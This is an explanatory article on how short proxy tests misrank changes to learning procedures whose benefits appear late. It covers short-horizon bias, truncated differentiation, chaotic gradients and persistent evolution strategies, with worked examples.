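# Measuring improvements to learning procedures whose benefits arrive late

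## Learning procedures and the delay before an improvement shows

A learning procedure is the set of rules by which an AI model learns from data. Its best-known part is the optimizer, the formula that turns the model's errors on each batch of examples into small changes to its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). A schedule sets the size of those changes throughout training, and the loss is the measure of error that training reduces. The procedure also includes the order of the data and the code that sets all of this.

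Researchers have long adjusted learning procedures by hand, but they now leave much of this work to programs, and increasingly to AI agents. These systems propose a change, train a model with it, measure the result, and keep or drop the change. Their decision depends heavily on when they measure. Early gains can disappear, and a change that looks useless or harmful in a short test can prove valuable at the end of training, in a larger model, after a later training stage, or through further changes that build on it.

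### The inner loop and the outer loop

The inner loop trains a model with a given learning procedure. The outer loop changes the procedure in the light of the result. Each proposed procedure, or proposed change to one, is a candidate. In the terms of the survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), an inner algorithm solves a task such as image classification, and an outer algorithm updates the inner one to improve an outer objective, which might be accuracy on new data or speed of learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this as one minimization inside another. With ω for the settings of the procedure and θ for the weights of the model, it amounts to:

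best ω = the ω that minimizes Σᵢ L(θᵢ(ω), test data of task i)

θᵢ(ω) = the θ that minimizes the training loss on task i under procedure ω

The second line assumes that the inner loop runs until it has found the best weights it can. In practice, the inner loop stops after a set amount of training, and the outer loop scores the weights at that point. The horizon is this amount of training, measured in steps (updates of the weights) or in compute.

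Several research fields use this pair of loops. One is meta-learning, which improves a learning method through experience with many learning problems. The formal definition in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) requires the modified learner to be better than the original at learning from additional experience, so the benefit always lies in the future. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists starting weights among the components that researchers have meta-learned. For example, the inner loop might use a few photographs to train a network to distinguish five bird species. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights so that the network needs fewer photographs to learn the next five species.

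A learned optimizer is an update rule with trainable parameters, fitted by an outer loop instead of written by hand. One design in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) is a three-layer network that receives a few facts about each weight, such as its current gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight), and returns a direction d and a magnitude m. The weight then moves by 0.001 · d · e^(0.001m). The outer loop fits this small network on four tasks that use 8-by-8-pixel images, and the researchers then use it to train language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters.

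In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days. Each trial run lasted at most five minutes, and the agent kept an edit only if the score improved. According to *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Some critics called this a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated search for good model designs, data and training settings. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker because they had no language model to write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

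*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) evolved training algorithms by having AI agents write optimizers in a small purpose-built programming language, train models of about 50 million to 514 million parameters with them, and derive new programs from the better ones. A longer comparison of the leading programs on a model of 1.1 billion parameters then decided the winner. The paper explains that the candidates that do best in the smaller-scale test can be brittle or specialized to short runs.

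### Two curves that cross

A cheap test of this kind is a proxy test, a stand-in for the outcome that matters. It may be a shorter run, a smaller model or an earlier training stage. To see how it can mislead, one needs the learning curve, the plot of a model's loss or accuracy against the amount of training. (Some authors plot the score against the amount of data instead, and those curves cross as well. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), the image network DenseNet121 beats MobileNetV2 with 24 training examples and loses to it with 240.)

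After t thousand steps, a hypothetical procedure A reaches a loss of 2.5 + 10/t, and a hypothetical procedure B reaches a loss of 2.0 + 60/t. A lower loss is better.

| Steps | Loss under A | Loss under B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.00 | 5.00 | A |
| 100,000 | 2.60 | 2.60 | tie |
| 1,000,000 | 2.51 | 2.06 | B |

An outer loop with a horizon of 20,000 steps chooses A over B by a wide margin, which is the wrong choice if the real run lasts a million steps.

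*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) compares direct training with a staged route that starts out behind. It gives the general condition for a crossing, which is that the trailing procedure's extra progress from then on must add up to its deficit. At 20,000 steps, B's loss is 2.0 higher than A's. From there, B's loss can still fall by 3.0 and A's by only 0.5, so B can recover up to 2.5, more than the 2.0 it needs. The two losses are equal at 100,000 steps, when B has recovered the full 2.0.

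Raising B's floor from 2.0 to 2.6 gives a new procedure, C. At 20,000 steps C has a loss of 5.6 and trails A by 2.6. It can recover at most 2.5 of that, so it never overtakes A, even though its loss falls exactly as fast as B's at every step. A steep curve is therefore poor evidence that a procedure will overtake later, unless one also knows where the curve will level off.

### What counts as delayed value

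Delayed value exists between two candidates when one ranks higher at the time of testing but lower on the outcome that matters. Let p be the score a candidate would average over many repetitions of the proxy test, and v its average score on the real outcome, with higher scores better on both. For candidates A and B, the condition is p(A) > p(B) and v(A) < v(B).

The definition applies only once someone has specified the outcome. In few-shot learning, a model must learn from a handful of examples, so the task itself is a short training run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) therefore exempt few-shot learning from their warnings in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*.

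The definition uses averages to exclude noise. Two runs of the same procedure with different random seeds end at slightly different losses, and a rerun can reverse their order. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, filter out such near-ties by counting a reversal only if the gap between two models is at least two percentage points of accuracy both before and after it. Among 1,000 small image networks that differed only in their seeds, the number of reversals that passed this filter was 23,817 between the first two checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training), then 74, then 1, then none. Networks with nearly equal accuracy kept changing order throughout. Among 192 networks of different widths, many large reversals continued throughout training. More repetitions reduce noise, but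 in the A/B example a hundred repeats of the 20,000-step test would only make the wrong answer more certain.

An improvement can also take long to measure even when its benefit is constant throughout training. Suppose a candidate lowers the loss by 0.01 at every point of training, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. It takes about 32 runs of each procedure before the difference reaches twice its standard error, although the true ranking is the same throughout training. The evolved optimizer that Li and colleagues selected fits this pattern in the final comparison. It led Muon, a strong existing optimizer, at every checkpoint from step 250 to step 3,000 and finished about 0.57% ahead, so a shorter comparison of the two would have picked the same winner.

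Reinforcement learning also involves a delay, because an action may affect the next situation and every later reward, as *Using deep reinforcement learning to speed up collective cell migration* explains for simulated cells that learn how to move. In chess, for example, a sacrifice may benefit the player only twenty moves later. This delay occurs within a single task, and the inner loop has to deal with it. Delayed value concerns the outer loop's choice between two ways of learning, and it can arise even when every reward is immediate.

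### Four places where the delay arises

Within one training run, an early test can misrank candidates because their curves cross after the test, as in the A/B example. Waiting somewhat longer does not always help. Städeli and colleagues compared the ranking of their 192 networks of varying width at each epoch (one pass through the data) with the final ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.814 at epoch 10 and fell to 0.551 at epoch 50, before rising toward 1 near the end at epoch 100. Horizons that are too short also systematically favor candidates that lower the loss early, an error known as short-horizon bias.

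A change to a learning procedure may help only once the model is large enough. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one AI agent through about a hundred experiments on the design of an image model. They report "cross-scale anti-transfer", in which decisions made on small models carry over badly to larger ones, and they propose retesting such decisions when the scale changes. The dataset also became harder when the limit on the model's size rose, so size alone may not explain the effect.

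Language models are also trained in stages, starting with pretraining on a large body of text, followed by fine-tuning on examples of the desired behavior and often by further training. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI on the training of a 30-billion-parameter model, ranks 13 checkpoints before and after a small fixed dose of fine-tuning. The checkpoint from step 159,000 ranked first before fine-tuning and third after it, while the one from step 210,000 rose from sixth to first. The gaps are small, around 0.6 points each way, and the team did not repeat the fine-tuning with other seeds. The checkpoints also come from a single run and differ in how much training they had received, so comparing them is only an analogy for comparing two learning procedures.

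The delay is longest when the benefit of one round of improvement appears only in later rounds. A tool or a set of notes that an agent saves during one task may do nothing for that task's score and still make the next task easier. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five AI agents on nine families of related research tasks and found that saved material helped them, on average, to reach stronger solutions sooner, although weak follow-up search could erase the benefit. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of judging a change by its long-run consequences to the success-story algorithm, a 1990s method that undid a system's changes to itself unless a lasting acceleration of reward followed. More recent work uses the term "metaproductivity" for the quality of a system's descendants, as distinct from the system's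 own score.

### Two errors, and why testers risk them

An outer loop that relies on a proxy test can reject a procedure whose benefits arrive late, as the 20,000-step test rejects B. In the three more varied populations that Städeli and colleagues studied, a rule that repeatedly dropped the weakest models lost an average of 6.4 percentage points of final accuracy compared with the best model available at the start. In six populations of more uniform networks, the same rule lost about half a point.

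The opposite error is to accept an early gain that fades. One of the learned optimizers that Huang and colleagues built beat Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon reached a lower loss at 1.3 billion. The largest model was also trained on fewer words per parameter, which may have contributed to the reversal.

A faded gain is easier to discover than a rejected late bloomer. Comparing the finished model with one trained the old way reveals the faded gain, but a rejected late bloomer usually leaves no evidence because nobody trains it further. Städeli and colleagues could count the late bloomers they had lost only because they had complete records of every run. Loops that keep a change only when it beats the current best are especially prone to rejecting late bloomers. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that such a rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, a search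 that accepts only immediate improvements and so never goes through a temporary decline to reach a better result.

Running every candidate to the end would remove the delay within a run, but it usually takes too much compute. Wu and colleagues note that fitting an optimizer or a schedule by gradient descent can take thousands of outer-loop updates, each of which contains an entire inner training run. To reduce the compute, researchers cut the inner runs to a few hundred steps. Evolutionary search has the same problem. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) gives each candidate full training runs, across several environments and seeds, and reports that the compute required restricts how widely the search can range.

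Testing candidates on large language models takes even more compute. *No Second Run* puts one frontier pretraining run at hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized processor) spread over months, and notes that most projects have the resources for only one full-length run. If a run took 200,000 GPU-hours, testing 700 candidates like those in Karpathy's experiment would take 140 million GPU-hours, or about nineteen months on ten thousand processors.

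Developers therefore test early, and this often works. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) examines settings for direct preference optimization, a way of fine-tuning language models on pairs of better and worse answers, and finds that useful information about the final ranking of settings appears early in training. The ranking was already highly stable at the first checkpoint for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, but settled more gradually at 14 billion. Some rankings fluctuated even after they had become informative, so the study uses early scores to decide which runs to train further and does not set a universal stopping point.

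## Short-horizon bias: judging a procedure on the start of training

The learning rate is the number that multiplies the gradient to set the size of each step. In 2018, Wu and colleagues showed that an outer loop with a short horizon, which judges learning rates by early scores, picks rates that are too small by several factors of ten. They named this error short-horizon bias, derived it in a model simple enough to solve by hand, and then reproduced it in neural networks.

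### The noisy quadratic model

A network's loss changes sharply when its weights move in some directions and hardly at all when they move in others. The curvature h of a direction measures this steepness. The noisy quadratic model, which Wu and colleagues borrowed from earlier work on automatic learning rates, keeps the differences in curvature and the randomness of training and drops everything else. Its loss is

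loss = ½ Σᵢ hᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ)²

where θᵢ is the model's position in direction i and cᵢ is the lowest point in that direction. The true lowest point is at zero. At each step, however, the optimizer sees a displaced one, because cᵢ takes a new random value with mean zero and variance σᵢ². Real training has similar noise, since each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples.

The gradient in direction i is hᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ), so shifting the lowest point changes the gradient by hᵢ times the shift. For the same σ², the gradient's variance is therefore ten thousand times larger at a curvature of 1 than at 0.01, and most of the visible noise comes from steep directions. Progress is slow in flat directions because their gradients are small even far from the optimum.

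Let A be the squared distance from the optimum in one direction, averaged over many runs. (Wu and colleagues write it as the squared mean of θ plus its variance, which is equal to A when the optimum is at zero.) The average loss is then ½ Σ h(A + σ²). No optimizer can reduce the σ² part, so the quantity to minimize is the excess loss, ½ Σ hA.

### The best learning rate for one step

With learning rate α, one step of plain gradient descent moves θ to (1 − αh)θ + αhc. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

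new A = (1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ²

The first term is the remaining distance, and the second is the noise that the step adds. A greedy rule looks only one step ahead and picks the α that minimizes ½ Σ h · (new A). Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α Σ h³(A + σ²) = Σ h²A, and hence

greedy α = Σ h²A / Σ h³(A + σ²)

The paper's derivation also covers momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The formula here is for the case where momentum is zero.

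High-curvature directions dominate both sums. A direction of curvature 0.01 has one ten-thousandth the weight of a direction of curvature 1 in the numerator and one millionth in the denominator.

### A worked example with two directions

Suppose the model has a steep direction with curvature 1 and a flat direction with curvature 0.01. In both, σ² is 1 and A starts at 100. The first greedy learning rate is (100 + 0.01)/(101 + 0.0001), or about 0.99. A step at this rate cuts A from 100 to 0.99 in the steep direction, but only to 98 in the flat one.

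The greedy rule then lowers the rate to 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26 in the next three steps. At a rate of 1, the steep weight would jump to the latest displaced minimum every time, and its A would stay at 1. A smaller rate averages over several of these displaced minima, which lowers the loss immediately. But it also slows progress in the flat direction, where the distance from the optimum shrinks by 1% per step at a rate of 1 but by only 0.02% at a rate of 0.02.

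The alternative is to hold the rate at 1 for 200 steps and then lower it to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to 1/101 at step 300.

| Step | Greedy rate | Excess loss, greedy | Held rate | Excess loss, held then lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 201 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 0.017 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.013 |

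The greedy schedule leads for 200 steps but finishes with about thirty times the other schedule's excess loss. Extending the test while the learning rate is 1 would help little, because noise in the steep direction alone keeps the excess loss at 0.5. Progress in the flat direction becomes visible only when the learning rate comes down.

A test can include that drop. In a larger version of the model, Wu and colleagues scored fixed learning rates after a given number of steps, and again after 50 more steps with a decaying rate. Small rates scored better at first, but larger ones did after the extra steps, and the two sets of curves had little obvious relation to each other.

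It also matters whether the outer loop scores the final loss or the average loss over the run. In the example, the average loss over all 300 steps is 0.45 for the greedy schedule and 0.42 for the other, so scoring by average loss would hide almost all of the thirtyfold difference in final loss.

### When the greedy rule is right

In this model, the bias occurs only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues proved that, without momentum, the greedy rate is the best choice for every horizon if there is a single direction or if all directions have equal curvature and noise. All directions then benefit from a lower rate at the same time, so lowering it does not sacrifice progress in a slow direction. Without noise, choosing both the rate and the momentum greedily is equivalent to conjugate gradient, which no other gradient-based optimizer can beat at any step of such a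 problem.

They tested this on a quadratic with 1,000 directions, comparing the loss after 250 steps. A schedule optimized for that final loss reached 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed learning rate and momentum and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. The optimized schedule hardly reduced the loss in the 50 steepest directions at first. It began to lower the learning rate after 50 steps, and the total loss then fell sharply. When they removed the noise, the greedy and optimized schedules matched.

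### The same error in neural networks

The first network experiment was offline, meaning that the outer loop retrained the network repeatedly to find a good schedule. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and learned to recognize the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Its learning rate at step t was

αₜ = α₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β

Wu and colleagues looked for the best starting learning rate α₀ and decay exponent β at horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best β differed by a factor of more than 100 between the shortest and longest horizons. Over 20,000 steps, a β of 0.1 lowers the rate by about 15%, while a β of 10 divides it by nearly ten million. But in the first 100 steps, a β of 10 lowers the rate by only 18%, so a 100-step test shows little of what a large β will do later.

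The researchers then trained networks for 20,000 steps with the schedule chosen at each horizon. The schedule chosen at 100 steps ended with more than 1,000 times the training loss of the one chosen at 20,000 steps. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the 100-step network was still severely undertrained. Even the schedule chosen at 1,000 steps gave a noticeably higher error on new digits than the 20,000-step one.

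In the online experiment, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training using a five-step lookahead. The researchers ran it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. From widely different starting values, the learning rate quickly dropped to very small values, and training progressed more slowly than with a hand-tuned fixed rate. The researchers then tried to remove the noise by using a single batch of examples for all five steps of the lookahead, but the learning rate became so large that training was unstable.

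Wu and colleagues gave these outer loops more memory and computation than would be practical in ordinary use, so that any failure would reflect the score and not a poor search. In earlier trials, weaker outer loops had sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to train well. Strengthening the search can therefore make the trained model worse if the score has a short horizon. The problem also extends to update rules with no explicit schedule. Adagrad, for example, divides each step by a quantity that grows throughout training, so its steps shrink. A learned optimizer could acquire a similar hidden decay from short training runs.

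### Speed settings and endpoint settings

A learning rate mainly determines how fast training approaches a solution. Other settings change the solution itself, such as weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, and data augmentation, which alters the training examples (by rotating images, for instance). In *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) argue that using a short horizon is less harmful for choosing these settings than for choosing ones that mainly affect speed.

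In the quadratic model, weight decay changes where a weight settles, but the learning rate does not, provided it is small enough for training to settle. If the loss along a direction has curvature h and its lowest point at c, then with weight decay of strength λ the weight settles at hc/(h + λ).

Raghu and colleagues tested their argument by tuning how far to rotate MNIST digits during pretraining, when the later task used digits rotated by about 90 degrees. One version of the outer loop differentiated through all 500 steps of pretraining and 500 steps of fine-tuning, and reached 88.0% accuracy in about 20 hours. A second version approximated the effect of pretraining and differentiated through just one step of fine-tuning. It reached 87.6% in about 30 minutes. The known best rotation gave 88.3% and the untuned starting value gave 80.1%, so the short horizon reduced accuracy very little.

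This is a toy problem with no speed setting for comparison. The method cannot tune the pretraining learning rate, because it relies on how a setting changes the point where pretraining converges. The remaining evidence comes largely from earlier studies that tuned endpoint settings over short horizons and did not observe a significant bias.

Real training also stops before it converges, so the distinction between the two kinds of setting is not sharp. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) points out that the weights at the end of a finite run certainly depend on the optimizer's settings. A setting that changes the endpoint can also take a long time to show its effect. In the two-direction example, a weight decay of 0.01 moves the endpoint by about 1% in the steep direction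 and halves it in the flat one. At a learning rate of 0.1, the flat weight needs about 500 steps to cover two-thirds of the way to its new endpoint, so a 50-step test would miss most of the change.

### When a longer horizon did not help

Clarke and colleagues compared two outer loops that tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay of small networks. The short-horizon version looked back five steps and updated the settings every ten steps within a single run. The full-horizon version differentiated through the entire run, updated the settings once, then restarted training. The table gives the average test error.

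| Task | Training steps | Updates, short horizon | Updates, full horizon | Error, short horizon | Error, full horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (regression) | 200 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Kin8nm (regression) | 200 | 20 | 30 | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| Power (regression) | 200 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 49 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Energy, longer run | 4,000 | 400 | 30 | 0.93 | 5.2 |

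The full horizon clearly helped on the small regression datasets and made almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the regression problems resemble the quadratic model more closely. They speculate that on Fashion-MNIST the optimizer gets stuck in similar local optima whatever the horizon.

The number of updates may also explain these results. The full-horizon version won where it made more updates than its rival, tied where it made half as many, and lost where it made 30 to the rival's 400. It also used 30 to 50 times as much computation, so its wins can't be attributed to the horizon alone. In a further test on Fashion-MNIST with equal computation, a 200-step horizon made fewer updates than a five-step one and again failed to beat it. Clarke and colleagues conclude that short-horizon bias is one factor among many, and that many slightly biased updates can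 be more useful than a few accurate ones.

They also tried giving every weight its own learning rate, which should in theory reduce the bias because steep and flat directions no longer share one rate. This cut the average error on the long Energy run from 0.96 to 0.6, though with wide uncertainty, but raised the error on Fashion-MNIST from 0.369 to 0.398.

### Later evidence on noise and curvature

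Later theory supports this picture in a more realistic loss landscape. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes the loss as a valley with steep hillsides and a river along the bottom. A large learning rate makes the weights bounce between the hillsides, which raises the loss in the short term, but it also moves them down the river faster. Lowering the rate at the end reduces the bouncing, and the loss then reflects that progress. The paper uses this to explain learning rate schedules that warm up, stay high for most of training and then decay.

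The claim that the bias requires noise is less well supported. Curvature is constant in the quadratic model, but in a real network it changes during training and responds to the learning rate. *Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues, 2024) studied automatic rules that choose the learning rate at each step to give a good immediate reduction in loss. Every step used all the training data, so there was no sampling noise. The rules still did worse in the long run than a well-chosen constant rate, although one of them was sometimes ahead early in training.

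The explanation involves sharpness, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. A step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the optimum in that direction by 1 − η × sharpness. If η × sharpness exceeds 2, the weights overshoot by more with each step. In ordinary training at a constant rate, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. The resulting oscillations push it back down, and it hovers near that value.

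The greedy rules prevent this correction. They hold η × sharpness just below 2, so the oscillations never build up and sharpness keeps rising. The higher sharpness forces a smaller learning rate, which allows sharpness to rise further. In one experiment the learning rate fell by a factor of about 1,000.

Roulet and colleagues then doubled the greedy step. Under the quadratic approximation that the greedy rule uses, a step of that size should not immediately reduce the loss. Networks trained with the doubled step still did better than those trained with the greedy rule. When each step used all the data, they also did better than networks trained with carefully tuned constant learning rates.

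*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) had already reported a related effect. In its experiments, cutting the learning rate partway through training made sharpness rise immediately, until it reached the new, higher limit or training ended. In a neural network, the learning rate therefore affects both the speed of training and the sharpness of the regions it passes through.

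Wu and colleagues had hoped that large batches, which reduce noise, might make short-horizon tuning safe. The results on sharpness weaken that hope, but not every automatic rule for setting the learning rate does badly. *On the Interplay Between Stepsize Tuning and Progressive Sharpening* (2023) compared two classical rules, also using all the data at each step. Armijo's rule, which requires a sufficient decrease in loss at every step, did worse than a constant rate. Polyak's rule, which lets the loss rise temporarily, performed well, and sharpness leveled off at low values.

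### Horizons in current use

Short horizons remain common because they save a lot of computation. *Online Hyperparameter Meta-Learning with Hypergradient Distillation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes one-step lookahead as among the most popular ways to tune large numbers of settings during training. This method needs one computationally demanding derivative calculation per training step. Tracing the effect of the settings back to the start of training at every step would take about T² such calculations over T steps, or about a million for a run of 1,000 steps.

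Learned optimizers now train on runs longer than the 100 steps typical in 2018, but still short compared with the runs they are intended for. *Celo* (2025) trained its optimizers on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps and chose the lengths on a logarithmic scale, so half the runs last fewer than about 450 steps and fewer than a quarter reach step 1,000. The score was the mean training loss over the run, which also gives weight to early progress. By comparison, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested their learned optimizers on image models trained for 50,000 steps.

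Huang and colleagues find that the bias toward early training persists even with a method that corrects for splitting a long run into short segments. They attribute this to starting every inner run from random weights, which gives the new optimizer much more practice on the opening steps, which it soon handles well, than on later steps, where it is more likely to fail. They therefore started many of the runs from saved later states and had the new optimizer imitate an established one at first. The combination substantially improved both designs they tested on small language models. Without the imitation, frequent restarts from later states made the outer loop unstable.

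## Assigning credit across a whole training run

To avoid short-horizon bias, an outer loop has to measure how a small change in the procedure affects the loss thousands of steps later. It can differentiate through every step of training, or train with slightly different procedures and compare the results. Both require a lot of computation on long runs, so researchers have looked for ways to work on short segments without missing the delayed effects.

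### Differentiating an unrolled run

Each training step turns one state into the next. The state θ contains the model's weights and anything the optimizer remembers, such as momentum. With ω again for the settings of the procedure, a step is θₜ = Φ(θₜ₋₁, ω). Unrolling a run means writing all T steps as one long formula, which the outer loop can then differentiate. If L is the loss at the end, the chain rule gives

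dL/dω = ∂L/∂θ_T · Σₜ (A_T · … · Aₜ₊₁) Bₜ

Bₜ is the direct effect of ω on step t. Each A describes how a small shift in the state before a step changes the state after it, so the product of A's carries the effect of step t to the end of the run. Lee and colleagues add a term for settings that, unlike a learning rate, enter the final loss directly.

In the simple case of gradient descent without noise in a single direction of curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − αh, so A is 1 − αh and Bₜ is −hθₜ₋₁. Every step then receives equal credit, contributing −h(1 − αh)^(T−1)θ₀ to the derivative of the final position.

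Reverse-mode differentiation works through this formula from the last step to the first. It can handle millions of settings at once, but it normally needs the stored state from every step. For a model of 124 million parameters, the weights and the Adam optimizer's two running averages take about 1.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a run of 10,000 steps would need about 15 terabytes. Forward-mode differentiation updates the derivatives at each training step and does not need past states, but its time and memory grow with the number of settings, so it suits a procedure with only a few.

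### Truncating the run

The usual remedy is truncated backpropagation, which differentiates through K steps at a time and treats the state at the start of each window as fixed. Memory falls from T states to K, and the outer loop can update ω after every window. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes this approximation as widely used for learned optimizers. However, steps before the window receive no credit.

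Differentiating through only the last steps of training can reverse the sign of the derivative. Suppose the learning rate stays at 0.1 for 300 steps on the noisy quadratic with curvatures 1 and 0.01. The derivative of the final loss with respect to the learning rate is about −1.37, so a higher rate would help. But a window containing only the last step gives about +0.05, which favors a lower rate, because it includes the added noise but not the slow progress in the flat direction. The window has to cover 51 steps before the derivative has the right sign, and even then it is almost zero.

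*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) tested truncated backpropagation on a toy problem with the same property. The method failed with windows of 1 and 10 steps and needed a window of about 100 to move in the right direction.

Longer training runs alone do not fix this. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) drew the number of windows and their lengths from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that some runs lasted much longer than usual. This exposed the learned optimizer to later stages of training, but each derivative still went back only to the start of its window.

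### Why exact gradients can be useless

Even with unlimited memory, differentiating through the whole run may not help, because the formula multiplies many A's together. If each step magnifies a small shift in the state by 1%, then 1,000 steps magnify it about 21,000 times, and 5,000 steps about 4 × 10²¹ times. When small shifts keep growing like this, training is chaotic, and tiny changes in the procedure lead to very different models. If each step instead shrinks the shift by 1%, only about 0.004% of it remains after 1,000 steps.

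Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, using a learned optimizer that trained a small network on MNIST digits. They removed all randomness, varied the optimizer's parameters along a line and plotted the average loss over the run. The plot was smooth for short runs, but parts of it were jagged for longer ones. They also measured how much the gradient varied under small random changes to the optimizer's parameters. This variance grew exponentially with the length of the run at some points on the line, and only modestly at others. They chose the starting point and line from ten candidates to highlight the instability, and many random directions were flat and well behaved.

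On a jagged surface, the exact gradient describes the nearest ripple and says little about the overall slope. A one-dimensional example adapted from the same paper has the loss

0.1 sin(20x) + (x/10)² + 0.1

Near x = 5, the broad bowl has a slope of 0.1, but the ripple makes the exact slope swing between about −1.9 and 2.1. Averaging the loss over random shifts of x with a standard deviation of 0.3 shrinks the ripple by a factor of more than 60 million and leaves the slope of the bowl unchanged.

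Averaging the exact gradients over the same shifts would give the same answer in principle. In a chaotic system, though, these gradients can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and so can the number of samples needed for an accurate average. Metz and colleagues point out that ignoring the derivatives and comparing only the losses can sometimes give a better estimate of the smoothed gradient.

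### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies do exactly that. The outer loop adds a random perturbation ε to the procedure's settings, trains a model, and compares its loss with that of a model trained with the opposite perturbation. Each ε is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M such pairs, the estimated gradient is

g = 1/(2Mσ²) · Σ ε [L(ω + ε) − L(ω − ε)]

Suppose ω is a single number, σ is 0.01, and one perturbation is 0.01. If the final loss is 2.98 when ω is raised by 0.01 and 3.02 when ω is lowered by 0.01, the estimate is 0.01 × (−0.04)/0.0002 = −2, so the outer loop should raise ω.

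The estimate is unbiased for the smoothed loss, which is the average loss over the perturbed procedures. If the loss is bounded, chaos in the inner loop cannot make the estimate explode. The method can also target quantities without a useful derivative, such as accuracy. Each update of ω requires many complete training runs, although these can run in parallel. The method also becomes less accurate as the number of settings grows.

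Truncated evolution strategies score each perturbed copy after only K steps from a shared starting state. The estimate is still smoothed, but it has the same short-horizon bias as truncated backpropagation.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Vicol and colleagues found a way to keep the short segments and remove this bias. Imagine a run with two segments and separate perturbations ε₁ and ε₂. The first loss depends only on ε₁. The second depends on both, because the second segment continues from the weights that the first one produced. Hypothetically:

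L₁ = 3 + ε₁

L₂ = 2 − 4ε₁ + 0.5ε₂

Raising the setting throughout the run changes the total loss at a rate of 1 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.5, so a higher setting is better. Truncated evolution strategies multiply L₁ by ε₁ and L₂ by ε₂, which captures only the immediate effects and gives 1 + 0.5 = +1.5. The missing −4 is the delayed effect of the first segment on the second.

Persistent evolution strategies (PES) multiply L₂ by ε₁ + ε₂ instead, which recovers the −4. In general, the outer loop maintains N copies of the training run and repeats these steps:

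1. It draws a new perturbation for each copy and trains that copy for K more steps from wherever it had got to.
2. It adds the perturbation to ξ, the running total of all perturbations that copy has received.
3. It multiplies the copy's loss over the segment by ξ, averages over the copies and divides by σ², which gives g = 1/(Nσ²) · Σ ξᵢLᵢ.
4. It updates ω and continues to the next segment without resetting the copies or their totals. At the end of the run, it starts again.

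The table compares the methods. F is the compute for one training step, and B is the extra compute for differentiating it. S is the size of the state, P is the number of settings in ω, and N is the number of perturbed copies.

| Method | Compute per update | Memory | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full differentiation | T(F + B) | TS | None | Can grow exponentially with T |
| Truncated backpropagation | K(F + B) | KS | Omits effects from before the window | Limited by the short window |
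| Evolution strategies, full run | NTF | NS | None for the smoothed loss | Grows with P |
| Truncated evolution strategies | NKF | NS | Omits effects from earlier segments | Grows with P |
| PES | NKF | N(S + P) | None for the smoothed loss | Also depends on the number of segments |

For a run of 10,000 steps with segments of 50, PES makes 200 updates for the compute that full-run evolution strategies need for one.

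The running totals can also add noise. If the gradients are identical throughout the run, dividing it into m segments reduces the variance in proportion to P/m. If the gradients are independent, the variance can grow as m² + Pm. In a test with a tiny language model on 10,000 characters of text, the variance first fell as the researchers cut the text into more segments, then rose linearly. Adding the exact gradient of the latest segment reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100.

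The guarantee against bias also assumes that ω stays fixed throughout the run, but the outer loop changes it after every segment. The later weights then partly reflect settings that are no longer in use. Small updates to ω limit this error but slow the search.

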